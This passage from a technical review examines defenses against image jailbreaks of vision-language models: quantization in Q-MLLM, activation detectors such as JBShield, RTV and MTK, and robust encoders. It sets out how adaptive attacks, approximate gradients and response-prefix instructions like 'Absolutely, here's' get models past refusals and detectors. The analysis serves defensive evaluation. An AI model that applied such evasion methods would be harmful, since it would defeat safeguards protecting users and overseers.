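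ALIGN seems to produce mixtures of this kind. Masry and colleagues averaged its weights over all the patches of 100 document images, and the highest weight on any token was 0.0118. Whitespace tokens were among those with the most weight. Averaging exaggerates the spread, since each patch could put most of its weight on a different word. But they argue that a patch contains too much information to match just one or a few words.

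The particular words also seem to matter less than one might expect. Only about 3,400 of the 128,000 tokens received more than negligible weight, and deleting all the others lowered the average document score by 0.1. According to Masry and colleagues, these 3,400 tokens cover the embedding space densely. The connector may therefore combine them to reach many different points in that space, largely regardless of what they mean as words.

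Researchers could test whether ALIGN's constraint helps refusals by attaching ALIGN and an ordinary connector separately to the same frozen language model, then comparing the unsafe answers each version gives when shown blank images, photos and perturbed images. Freezing the language model would prevent visual training from changing its refusals.

### What a correction has to keep

The nearest-word swap would leave a typed jailbreak unchanged, and typed jailbreaks can be very effective. Ding and colleagues gave LLaVA-1.5-7B harmful requests as text, with no image, and it answered 10.8% of them unsafely. When they added an instruction to begin the answer with "Absolutely, here's", the rate rose to almost 99%. If a correction left an image of that instruction readable to the model, the model would probably be just as vulnerable.

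Moving an image's embedding closer to text can also make harmless content look harmful. If a photo of kitchen knives turns into the word "weapons" repeated several times, the model could refuse a question about how to sharpen the knives.

A stronger correction removes more of an attack but also more of the image's detail. If a user sends a photo of a bomb and asks how to make the object, the model has to recognize the bomb both to give harmful instructions and to refuse because the request is dangerous. A correction that reduced the bomb to a vague "device" might prevent either response. The same loss of detail could keep the model from distinguishing a poisonous mushroom from an edible one.

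Corrections in later layers may face a milder conflict. *Two Birds, One Projection* (2026) measured how images shift the last layer's hidden states in safety tests and in ordinary tasks. The two shifts had cosine similarities of 0.62 and 0.60 in the models compared, so removing what they share might improve both safety and ordinary performance. *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models* pushes hidden states toward refusal only along directions that harmless inputs don't use. Unlike a correction at the connector output, these methods can take the typed request into account.

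## Restricting image embeddings to a fixed codebook

A developer can also limit visual tokens to a fixed list of allowed vectors. The nearest-word swap uses the vocabulary table as that list. *Vector quantization* uses a list learned during training, called a codebook, and replaces each vector with the closest entry. Zhao, Li and colleagues built *Q-MLLM*, a vision-language model designed around this step to defend against image jailbreaks, and presented it at the security conference NDSS in February 2026.

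### From a patch to a codebook entry

Q-MLLM starts out much like LLaVA-1.5. CLIP turns an image into 576 patch vectors and one extra vector that summarizes the whole image, which LLaVA-style models normally discard. A linear connector maps all 577 vectors to the length of the language model's input embeddings. Q-MLLM then compares each patch's visual token $z$ with 16,000 codebook entries $e_i$ and replaces it with the closest one by straight-line distance:

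$$\tilde z = e_k, \qquad k = \arg\min_i \lVert z - e_i \rVert^2$$

Suppose a two-dimensional codebook has entries at (30, 20) and (20, 35). A visual token at (32, 24) and a slightly perturbed copy at (31, 25) both become (30, 20), the nearest entry, so the perturbation disappears. But quantization enlarges a small change that crosses the boundary between two entries. Moving a token from (25.5, 27) to (24.5, 28), a distance of 1.4, switches its entry and moves the output by 18.

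The summary vector has its own 128-entry codebook, which works as a content filter. To label the entries, Zhao and colleagues ran 50 images from each of seven harmful categories and 500 neutral images through the model and recorded which entry each image matched. An entry counts as harmful if more than 60% of its images come from one harmful category. When a new image matches a harmful entry, Q-MLLM refuses before the language model runs. Otherwise, the language model receives the 576 quantized patches and the typed request.

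### What the codebooks learn

The training data are the same as for LLaVA-1.5. The first stage trains the connector and both codebooks while the encoder and the language model stay frozen. Each codebook has a quantization loss:

$$L_{\text{vq}} = \lVert \mathrm{VQ}(z) - \mathrm{sg}[z] \rVert^2 + 0.25\, \lVert z - \mathrm{sg}[\mathrm{VQ}(z)] \rVert^2$$

$\mathrm{VQ}(z)$ is the entry closest to $z$. The stop-gradient operation, $\mathrm{sg}$, makes the training software treat whatever is inside the brackets as a constant. The first term therefore moves the entry toward the visual token, and the second moves the visual token toward the entry. The full loss for this stage is

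$$L = L_{\text{generative}} + 0.5\,(L_{\text{vq-patch}} + L_{\text{vq-summary}}) + 0.1\, L_{\text{semantic}}$$

The generative loss is lower when the language model predicts an image's caption well. The semantic loss pulls the summary vector's entry toward the language model's last-layer representation of the caption. The second stage trains only the language model.

None of these terms rewards a patch entry for resembling a word embedding. The quantization loss places the entries where the connector's outputs already lie. If those outputs are far from text, as they are in LLaVA-1.5, the entries will be too. The semantic loss involves text, but its target is a hidden state, not an input embedding. It also applies to the summary vector, which never enters the language model, so it can affect the patches only through the connector that the patches and the summary vector share.

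Q-MLLM's visual tokens can therefore be just as off-manifold relative to the vocabulary table as LLaVA's, even though they always lie exactly on the codebook. Zhao and colleagues do not report the tokens' distance from text embeddings.

### Results on attacks and ordinary questions

The table gives defense success rates, the share of attacks that, according to GPT-4o, failed to produce a harmful answer. ImgJP and VAA (another name for VAJM) are perturbation attacks. The limits for ImgJP are on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

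| Attack | LLaVA-1.5 | ETA | Q-MLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImgJP, changes up to 8 | 58.5% | 96.1% | 100% |
| ImgJP, changes up to 16 | 54.4% | 95.6% | 100% |
| ImgJP, unlimited | 26.2% | 94.6% | 100% |
| VAA, unlimited | 50.0% | 90.0% | 97.5% |
| FigStep | 43.0% | 92.2% | 96.6% |
| MM-SafetyBench | 64.8% | 84.1% | 96.5% |
| Average | 49.5% | 92.1% | 98.4% |

The VAA test had only 40 requests, so 97.5% means one failure. Q-MLLM also answered that request without an image, so the failure isn't evidence against quantization. The method also worked on another architecture, raising InstructBLIP's average from 51.9% to 95.9%.

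When asked to describe pictures of harmful things, Q-MLLM had a defense success rate of 75.9%, compared with 1.0% for LLaVA-1.5. Most of this improvement comes from the 128-entry filter. The pictures include alcohol, cigarettes and knives, and GPT-4o was instructed to count any reference to these as harmful. The filter rejects 83% of knife pictures whatever the user asks, so it would also block many harmless questions. The reported false positive rate of 3.6% covers only neutral images, so it doesn't include these refusals.

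Quantization had mixed effects on ordinary tasks. On POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that are not in the picture, the average score fell from 83.3 to 78.9. MM-Vet fell from 29.2 to 27.9. ScienceQA accuracy rose from 61.2% to 66.2%, but the gain may only reflect a low baseline, since Liu, Shang and colleagues measured 68.0% for an undefended LLaVA-1.5-7B. Zhao and colleagues raised the POPE score back to 83.9 by fine-tuning on a newer dataset, but they report no safety results for the retrained model.

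It's hard to tell how much of the safety improvement comes from quantizing the patches, because the paper doesn't compare Q-MLLM with an otherwise identical model without the codebook. The paper also names Q-MLLM's language model as Llama2-7B but cites the work that introduced Vicuna, so the comparison with LLaVA-1.5 may involve language models with different refusal training. The 128-entry filter also checks every image, so it could have rejected some of MM-SafetyBench's pictures by itself.

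Zhao and colleagues suggest that quantization blurs the harmful content in FigStep and MM-SafetyBench images. An attack that fails because the model can't read the picture still counts as a success for the defense. But Q-MLLM can still read some text, since its score on the text-reading part of MM-Vet fell only from 21.2 to 19.4.

Q-MLLM produced no harmful answers when the researchers typed the FigStep and MM-SafetyBench requests without images, and adding the images raised the rate to only about 3.5%. If Q-MLLM's codebook entries do lie far from text, its refusals worked almost normally despite that distance, which would be some evidence against the idea that distance from text disables refusals.

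### Blocked gradients

Zhao and colleagues attribute the results on perturbation attacks mainly to blocked gradients. The attacker uses gradients to work out which pixel changes would lower the loss, a number that measures how far the model is from giving the answer the attacker wants. In Q-MLLM, a tiny pixel change normally leaves all 576 tokens matched to the same codebook entries, so the language model's input stays the same. The gradient is then zero, and the attacker can't use it to choose pixel changes.

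As evidence, they ran the unlimited ImgJP attack for 2,000 steps with a request to design a weapon. Against LLaVA-1.5, the loss fell below 50 after 500 steps. Against Q-MLLM, it fell for about 250 steps and then stopped improving. Quadrupling the step size caused bigger jumps in the loss before it leveled off at around 500 steps, while smaller step sizes barely changed the loss.

The early fall suggests that some gradient information got through, because a gradient of exactly zero would have given the attack no direction to follow. Q-MLLM's connector comes before the quantization step, so it can learn from captions only if the training software substitutes an approximate gradient for the one that quantization blocks. An attacker who has the weights can use an approximation too. The attacker can also remove the stop-gradient operation, which Zhao and colleagues list as part of the defense,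 because it is only an instruction in software that the attacker runs.

Defenses of this kind have a poor record. *Gradient masking* means that a defense deprives attackers of useful gradients without necessarily removing the inputs that fool the model. Standard attacks then fail, so the defense looks robust even if it isn't. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses for image classifiers from a leading machine learning conference and found that seven relied on this effect. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partially, using approximate gradients and related techniques.

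Athalye and colleagues also list five warning signs of masked gradients, and Q-MLLM's results show two of them. An attack with no limit on pixel changes fails to reach 100% success, and raising the limit doesn't help the attacker. ImgJP's success rate against LLaVA-1.5 rose from 41.5% at the lowest limit to 73.8% with no limit, but it stayed at zero against Q-MLLM.

The first sign is weaker evidence for jailbreaks than for classifiers. With unlimited changes, an attacker can turn a photo of a cat into a photo of a dog, so every classifier should fail. But there may be no image that makes a language model answer a harmful request. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) also warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a defense can show none of the signs and still be unsound.

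Testing attacks that use no gradients would help settle the question, but Zhao and colleagues did not test any and say they cannot guarantee robustness against them. They expect such attacks to be difficult, partly because the attacker can choose from only 16,000 patch vectors. However, attackers who optimize strings of text have a similarly limited choice and still succeed. In audio, *Audio Jailbreak Attacks* (Ma, Luo et al., 2025) reports an average success rate of 89% without gradients against SpeechGPT, which turns speech into discrete units. The test used only 60 questions, though, and the model had weak safeguards.

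### Attacks on models that quantize images by design

Chameleon, a model from Meta, turns every image into codes from a fixed vocabulary before the language model processes it. *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (2024) tested two versions of a perturbation attack on Chameleon. The table shows how often each version succeeded when the images went through the real tokenizer, which assigns the codes, and when a smooth approximation replaced it.

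| Attack version | Approximate tokenizer | Real tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| More successful | 71.3% | 47.5% |
| Less successful | 70% | 0% |

Quantization made the attacks harder. The better version of the attack lost about a third of its success rate, which fell to nearly half, and its images did not transfer to other models. Testing only the other version would have made the defense look perfect, which is a reason to be careful with Q-MLLM's 100% against ImgJP.

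A newer study, *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* (Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues, 2026), found that small perturbations can badly disrupt quantized models. The researchers attacked UniTok-MLLM, which combines the UniTok image tokenizer with Llama 2, using an approximate gradient to get past the quantization step. Without an attack, the model correctly answered an average of 66.9% of questions about images across three benchmarks. Changing each pixel value by at most 2 out of 255 lowered this to 10.0%, and a limit of 4 lowered it to 6.4%. Both limits are smaller than any in Q-MLLM's tests.

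These tests measured wrong answers instead of jailbreaks, and making a model answer wrongly is usually easier than making it give harmful instructions. Bhagwatkar and colleagues also show a few examples in which a perturbed photo made the model write a caption they had chosen, such as an insult or a request to transfer money. This is closer to a jailbreak because the attacker controls the output, though the model had no harmful request to refuse.

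UniTok also quantizes much more finely than Q-MLLM. It describes each position in an image with eight codes, each from a codebook of 4,096 entries, which allows $2^{96}$ combinations, compared with 16,000 (about $2^{14}$) for Q-MLLM. With coarser quantization, a token may have to move farther before it is assigned a different entry, so UniTok's weakness doesn't prove that Q-MLLM has the same one.

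Bhagwatkar and colleagues recovered part of the lost accuracy by adversarially training the tokenizer's encoder to give a perturbed image nearly the same vectors as the original. They left the codebook and the language model unchanged. With training perturbations of up to 8, accuracy under attack rose to 47.1% for attack perturbations of up to 2 and 39.4% for those of up to 4, but accuracy without an attack fell to 59.1%.

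This suggests that an encoder with stable outputs matters more than quantization. Image encoders such as RobustCLIP get similar training without a codebook. Combining such an encoder with Q-MLLM's codebook might work better than either alone, since smaller changes in the encoder's output would move fewer tokens from one codebook entry to another.

### How much fits through the codebook

A finite codebook limits how much information an image can carry into the language model. Choosing one of 16,000 entries takes $\log_2 16{,}000 \approx 13.97$ bits, so 576 choices carry at most

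$$576 \times 13.97 \approx 8{,}000 \text{ bits}$$

The original pixels take up about 2.7 million bits, so the codebook removes most of the attacker's freedom. But a quantized image can still hold almost as much as a text prompt of 576 tokens, which can hold about 8,600 bits. That is enough for several paragraphs, and attackers sometimes need far less. In the Chameleon study, an optimized text string of 20 tokens succeeded 63.8% of the time. Twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 carry about 300 bits.

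The figure of 8,000 bits is an upper limit, because the encoder and connector may be unable to produce many of the possible sequences of entries. An attacker also has to find an image that produces a useful sequence, which could be much harder than typing text. An attack on Q-MLLM could therefore fail, even though the size of its codebook doesn't rule one out.

A model can remain vulnerable even under a much tighter limit. Bhagwatkar and colleagues also attacked TiTok, a tokenizer that represents an image with 128 codes from a codebook of 8,192, or 1,664 bits in all. Perturbations of up to 4 lowered the average accuracy of FuseLIP, a model that uses TiTok for classification and image retrieval, from 77.3% to 0.6%.

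Quantization did little to stop a separate attack, which targeted only the tokenizer, from changing the images' codes. At the same limit, this attack changed about 127 of the 128 codes in the images that fooled FuseLIP. But it also changed 125 or 126 codes in images that FuseLIP still classified correctly, so changing nearly all the codes doesn't ensure that an attack works.

### Detection before and after quantization

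Q-MLLM quantizes every visual token to an exact codebook entry before it enters the language model, so the token's distance from the codebook is always zero. A detector placed after this step could look only for unusual combinations of entries.

Results from Chameleon suggest that flagging images whose codes have high perplexity, or low predictability, can fail badly. The attack images had lower perplexity than benign images, so a detector using this method would have ranked them as more normal.

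A detector placed just before quantization would have more information than one placed after it. Q-MLLM already computes the distance between each visual token and its closest codebook entry, then discards it, so using that distance for detection would add almost no computation. The distance is a nearest-neighbor score with the codebook as its reference distribution. Tokens from a perturbed image might lie unusually far from every entry, but Zhao and colleagues do not report these distances for attacks or ordinary images. An attacker who knew about the score could look for images whose tokens stay close to the entries.

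## How the defenses hold up when the attacker knows them

Nearly all detection results so far come from attacks not designed to avoid detection. Detectors usually do much worse when the attacker knows about them. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested HiddenDetect on typed harmful requests followed by optimized strings of text. It caught 83% of the standard attacks, but only 4% after they redesigned the attack to evade it.

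### What an adaptive evaluation must include

Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one that the attacker builds after the defense is complete, using knowledge of how it works. If the developer then changes the defense, the evaluation needs a new attack.

An evaluation starts from a threat model, which specifies what the attacker wants, can do and knows. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that a defense's claims are often impossible to disprove without one. For a detector at the connector output, an attack succeeds only if the image gets a harmful answer from the model and the detector doesn't flag it. The threat model must also specify whether the attacker can change pixels freely or only slightly.

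Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the defense works, which here would include the encoder, the connector, the scoring formula and the threshold. A developer may keep a small secret, as with an encryption key, but only if it is easy to replace and attackers can't work it out by sending queries.

Keeping the reference images secret would probably not help much. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, evaded a detector that compared handwritten digits with a collection of normal ones. Their attack worked equally well when they had only a small, separate set of digits instead of the detector's collection.

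A detector's success against existing attacks is weak evidence that it will stop an attacker who knows about it. Those attacks weren't designed to keep their embeddings ordinary, so a standard perturbation attack may produce outlying visual tokens that are easy to detect. Running more tests of the same kind doesn't solve this. Carlini and colleagues point out that a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure that occurs once in a billion inputs, whereas an attacker searches for that failure deliberately.

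Athalye and colleagues also suggest trying several attacks and using the best one for each image. If two attacks each succeed on a different half of the test images, their average success rate is 50%, but an attacker who tries both succeeds on all of them.

### The record of earlier detectors

Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten of the methods they examined for detecting adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel them. Five of the methods gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

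One of the ten detectors is similar to a distance check on embeddings. It measures how close an image's features in the classifier's last hidden layer are to those of training images with the same label. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, 80% of the attack images looked more normal by this measure than the originals, even though the attack was not designed to evade the detector.

Another detector read an inner layer and caught 99% of simple attacks. Against a stronger attack that was also not designed to evade the detector, it caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of ordinary images. An attack designed to evade the detector defeated it completely, with changes still too small to see.

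A third detector found a difference between attacks and normal images in the directions where images vary least, but the difference came from the blank borders of the handwritten digits and disappeared on photographs. Carlini and Wagner also produced successful attacks that changed images only in the directions where they vary most. This suggests that filters such as EigenShield, which keep those directions, could let similar attacks through.

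Researchers then began testing their own defenses with adaptive attacks, but often not well enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) studied thirteen defenses from leading machine learning conferences. The developers of almost all of them had tried adaptive attacks, yet Tramèr and colleagues got past all thirteen defenses using only known techniques. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defense without adapting it to the new one.

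Defenses for language models have done no better. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material the model processes). Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses.

Four of the twelve were separate detectors that screen text for prompt injections. Three let through more than 90% of the attacks, and the fourth, PIGuard, let through 71%. Many successful injections looked like routine office instructions, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also flag many harmless messages. Combining several detectors did not stop the attacks either. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks.

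In a selected set of tests, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, and the human participants in a public competition collectively succeeded in all of them. An evaluation that uses only automated attacks can therefore make a defense look stronger than it is.

Researchers have also evaded detectors that read a language model's activations, including ones based on Mahalanobis distance, according to *Revisiting JBShield*.

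### One inequality against 338,688 pixel values

There is a simple argument that no outlier check can stop an informed attacker. An image for LLaVA-1.5 has 338,688 color values, and the attacker controls them all. The detector adds one requirement,

$$s(Z) \le \tau$$

where $s(Z)$ is the image's score and $\tau$ the threshold. An equation would typically remove one of the attacker's 338,688 degrees of freedom, and an inequality removes none.

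One small change to the pixels raises the chance of a harmful answer fastest, and another lowers the detector's score fastest. Unless these two changes are exact opposites, some small change does both. In so many dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so the changes would be opposites only if something tied the two goals together. Giving each of the 576 visual tokens its own threshold changes little, because the attacker still has 588 color values to adjust for each threshold.

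Zhang and colleagues make a similar point about SaP, a text detector that accepts hidden states inside a region with many flat faces. Each face adds an inequality that an attack must satisfy to avoid detection. The attack still had plenty of room after satisfying them all, and SaP caught none of the adaptive attacks that Zhang and colleagues ran.

The number of inequalities is a poor measure of how strict a detector is. Let $Z_0$ be the visual tokens of one photo. The requirement $\lVert Z - Z_0 \rVert \le 0$ is a single inequality, and only $Z_0$ satisfies it. No attack could succeed against this detector, because the language model would only ever receive the tokens of that photo, but the detector would be useless because it would also reject every other photo. A usable detector has to accept a region large enough for ordinary images, and its robustness depends on whether that region also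 contains embeddings that lead to harmful answers.

Suppose a model answers harmful requests whenever a certain component of its visual tokens reaches 2. In ordinary images, this component follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A detector that measures an unrelated component doesn't hinder the attacker. A detector can stop every attack by flagging all images in which the first component reaches 2, but it will also flag about 2.3% of ordinary images. If the model answered harmful requests once the component reached 1, the detector would have to flag 16% of ordinary images to stop every attack.

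Whether evading the detector conflicts with the attacker's goal depends on the attack and the model. There is no conflict when a blank or irrelevant image is enough to weaken refusals, as in LLaVA-1.5, because the attacker can use an ordinary photo. Typographic attacks create little conflict if the reference distribution includes documents. Perturbation attacks might create some conflict if the model complies only when given unusual visual tokens.

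A Mahalanobis score over 4,096 directions leaves an attacker a lot of room. If ordinary tokens follow a bell curve in each direction and the detector flags the most unusual 1%, a token with an average score could move about 14 standard deviations in a single direction without being flagged. The encoder and connector may be unable to produce such a token, however.

A detector at the connector output measures how far an input is from ordinary images. That distance has no built-in connection to refusal, so evading the detector would make it harder to get past refusal only by chance. Detectors inside the language model have a better chance of holding up because they can measure something the attack has to change.

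### What a robust detector would imply

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that if a classifier with a detector withstands all perturbations up to size $\epsilon$, it can be used to build a classifier that withstands perturbations up to $\epsilon/2$ without rejecting any inputs.

Suppose the detector works for perturbations up to 8, and someone changes a photo of a cat by 4. The new classifier first runs the detector on the altered photo. If the detector accepts the photo, the label it gives is right. If not, the classifier searches all images within 4 of the altered photo for one that the detector accepts. The original photo is one such image. Any accepted image the classifier finds is at most 4 + 4 = 8 from the original, so the detector must label it a cat.

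The search would take far too long for this classifier to be usable in practice. But the construction needs no extra training data, and current evidence suggests that robust classifiers are limited more by data than by computing power. A claim of strong detection is therefore about as surprising as a claim of strong classification at half the distance.

Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors and found that the reported results for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any known. For one of the 12, which used Mahalanobis distance on a classifier's features, the results implied at least 81% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under perturbations of up to 10 out of 255, when the best classifier reached 59%. Most of the 14 had been tested only against fixed attacks.

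Results with mathematical guarantees fit the theorem closely, and weak attacks can't inflate these results. For example, one detector had a guaranteed accuracy of 37% at a distance of 8/255, close to the 39% of a classifier at half that distance.

The same reasoning seems to carry over to perturbation jailbreaks. If every accepted image within $\epsilon$ of an ordinary photo gets a safe and useful answer, a system could search for an accepted image near a flagged one and use that instead. A robust flagging defense would thus imply a robust, though impractical, correcting defense at half the distance. The theorem doesn't apply to blank images or typographic attacks, which are not small changes to a photo. Jailbreak research also has no established record of robust correction to compare a new claim against.

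### JBShield and its replacement

*Revisiting JBShield* covers one defense that failed an adaptive test and another that largely passed. JBShield gives each text prompt two scores, one for harmful content and one for signs of a jailbreak, and flags the prompt only if both are high. Its developers had reported an attack success rate of 0% on Llama 3 8B.

An attack not designed to evade JBShield succeeded in 6.1% of cases, while one designed to evade it succeeded in 53.4%. The second attack lowered the score for harmful content but left the jailbreak score high, which was enough because JBShield flags an input only when both scores are high. Refitting JBShield to different numbers of examples did not fix this, and in one case the attack's success rate rose to 64.1%.

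These rates exclude requests for which the search produced no candidate attack. The 53.4% is a share of the 88 candidates found for 100 requests, so the attack succeeded on about 47 of the 100. JBShield's second component edits hidden states to restore refusals, and adding it lowered the rate to 30.7%.

The paper's replacement is RTV (Representation Trajectory Verification), which measures how closely hidden states align with a refusal direction. It takes 15 measurements, one at each of the last five token positions in three layers, and uses Mahalanobis distance to flag prompts that are far from both ordinary harmless prompts and openly harmful ones. RTV lets openly harmful prompts through because the model can be expected to refuse them.

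With a threshold intended to flag 5% of ordinary prompts, RTV caught all 164 attacks designed for JBShield. Even when the attacker knew RTV's layers, calibration data and threshold, the best attack designed for RTV succeeded on only 7% of requests and took 13 times as many search steps. Most defenses do much worse in adaptive tests.

The attacks overcame the model's refusals about 95% of the time, but their overall success rate was low because they rarely evaded the detector, RTV, as well. The paper's explanation is that suppressing refusal moves the hidden state in the opposite direction from the one needed to imitate a harmless prompt.

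That explanation is doubtful. The paper defines the refusal direction as the average state for harmful prompts minus the average for harmless ones, so moving away from refusal should make a state more like those for harmless prompts. But in its measurements, harmless prompts align with the refusal direction and harmful ones point against it, which is the reverse of what the definition implies. The apparent conflict may therefore come from a flipped sign.

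The paper's more convincing explanation is that controlling one layer gives an attacker little control over the next. The attacks designed for JBShield moved the hidden state to a middle zone at layer 18, but by layer 32 the model's processing had pulled it back toward the harmful prompts. To evade RTV, an attacker has to get all 15 measurements right at once.

An attacker who knows the defense may find it easier to evade with images than with text. The tests covered only text, where the attacker chooses from a fixed list of tokens. Nasr and colleagues call gradient-based attacks on text unreliable, whereas simple ones that need little compute have repeatedly broken defenses for images. *Revisiting JBShield* leaves open whether RTV would withstand an attacker who can change embeddings directly. An image attacker is closer to having that ability than a text attacker, because small pixel changes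 move the visual tokens smoothly.

The 7% is also not an upper limit for text. A longer search might not have helped much, since most attempts used nearly all of the 600 steps allowed but successful ones took only 181 on average. A different attack might do better. RTV caught just 58% of prompts from PAIR, in which a language model keeps rewriting a request in natural language, and those prompts weren't designed to evade RTV. An attacker who knew RTV's weaknesses would probably start with prompts like these.

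### Following a prompt's neighbors through the layers

Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK), Zhang and colleagues' detector, also combines evidence from many layers. It stores the hidden states of 800 harmless and 800 harmful prompts. At each layer, it ranks all 1,600 from nearest to farthest from the new prompt and records the average rank of the ten nearest harmless ones. This average is 5.5 if those ten are also the ten nearest overall, and 35.5 if 30 harmful prompts are nearer than all ten.

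A harmless prompt should have low ranks at every layer. A jailbreak tends to lie near harmful prompts at some layers and near harmless ones at others. MTK passes the sequence of ranks to an isolation forest trained only on harmless prompts. An isolation forest is an anomaly detector that flags points that a few random splits can separate from the rest.

The table compares MTK with four other detectors, each tested against a version of the same text attack adapted to that detector. HSF is a small classifier that takes the last layer's hidden states as input.

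| Detector | Standard attacks caught, Llama 2 | Adaptive attacks caught, Llama 2 | Adaptive attacks that succeeded undetected, Llama 2 | Same, Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 83% | 4% | 78% | 90% |
| SaP | 73% | 0% | 62% | 92% |
| HSF | 38% | 28% | 48% | 90% |
| GradSafe | 71% | 12% | 50% | 81% |
| MTK | 95% | 76% | 17% | 13% |

MTK did far better than the others, though the last two columns are approximate. Zhang and colleagues multiplied the attack's success rate by the share of attacks that escaped detection, which assumes the two are independent. For MTK on Llama 2, 72% of the attacks succeeded and 24% escaped detection, so the true share that did both could be anywhere from 0% to 24%.

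A bigger concern is whether the attacks on MTK were strong enough. Ranks stay constant under tiny changes and then jump, so they give the attacker no useful gradient, much as in defenses that rely on gradient masking. Zhang and colleagues therefore optimized their attacks against smooth approximations of what MTK measures. In one of their three attacks, giving evasion more weight *raised* the detection rate from 75% to 100%, so that approximation was evidently a poor guide to evading MTK. Tramèr and colleagues found the same kind of flaw in many earlier evaluations, so a better attack may well exist.

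For images, Zhang and colleagues tested MTK only against existing attacks. Its average AUROC was 0.940 on LLaVA-1.6 and 0.924 on Qwen-VL-Chat. They took the harmless reference and test images from different datasets, which makes these results more credible than JailDAM's original ones. JailDAM averaged only 0.627 on LLaVA in the same test. HiddenDetect averaged 0.928 on LLaVA but failed badly against an adaptive text attack, so MTK's high scores against existing attacks don't show that it would withstand an attacker who knows the defense.

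### Encoders trained to resist perturbations

A developer can also limit how far pixel changes move the embeddings. In *Securing Vision-Language Models with a Robust Encoder Against Jailbreak and Adversarial Attacks*, Hossain and Imteaj (2024) describe Sim-CLIP+, a version of CLIP fine-tuned for this purpose. During training, they perturb each image to create an adversarial copy and pass both through the encoder.

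Training maximizes the cosine similarity between the two outputs, so that both versions of an image produce vectors pointing in nearly the same direction. An encoder could also do this by giving every image the same output, which would make it useless. To prevent that, training holds one output fixed while adjusting the other toward it, then swaps their roles. The trained encoder replaces the original CLIP, and the rest of the vision-language model stays the same.

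A stable encoder, whose outputs move little when the input is perturbed, would make a detector harder to fool. Suppose the detector flags any visual token whose distance to its nearest reference vector is above 10. If a perturbation can move a token by at most 3, it can change this distance by at most 3. A token at a distance of 14 would stay at least 11 away, so the detector would still flag it. If the perturbation could move the token by 30, the attacker might reduce the distance to almost zero.

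But the same stability can leave the detector with less to find. If a harmful answer requires moving a token's embedding by a distance of 5, an encoder that limits movement to 3 stops the attack without a detector. If the encoder allows movement up to 8, the attack can succeed, and the detector may miss it because an embedding that has moved by only 5 may still look ordinary. Adding a detector helps only when the remaining attacks have to move embeddings outside the range of ordinary inputs.

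Adversarial training doesn't guarantee any such limit. The encoder learns to resist the perturbations found during training, but a stronger attack may find others. Cosine similarity also doesn't depend on vector length, so a perturbation could still change the length of the encoder's output, and the connector could enlarge whatever difference remains. Hossain and Imteaj write that their training works partly by "effectively obfuscating gradients". This is a reason to test the encoder with attacks that don't depend on accurate gradients, although they present it as an advantage.

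Limits on perturbation size also matter less for jailbreaks than for other attacks on images. Someone trying to fool a road-sign classifier may need the sign to look unchanged to other people, but a jailbreaker supplies the image and can change it completely. A robust encoder could still help, because large changes in the embeddings would require large changes in the picture. The attacker might end up with an image that visibly shows something harmful, which an ordinary content filter would be more likely to recognize than faint noise.
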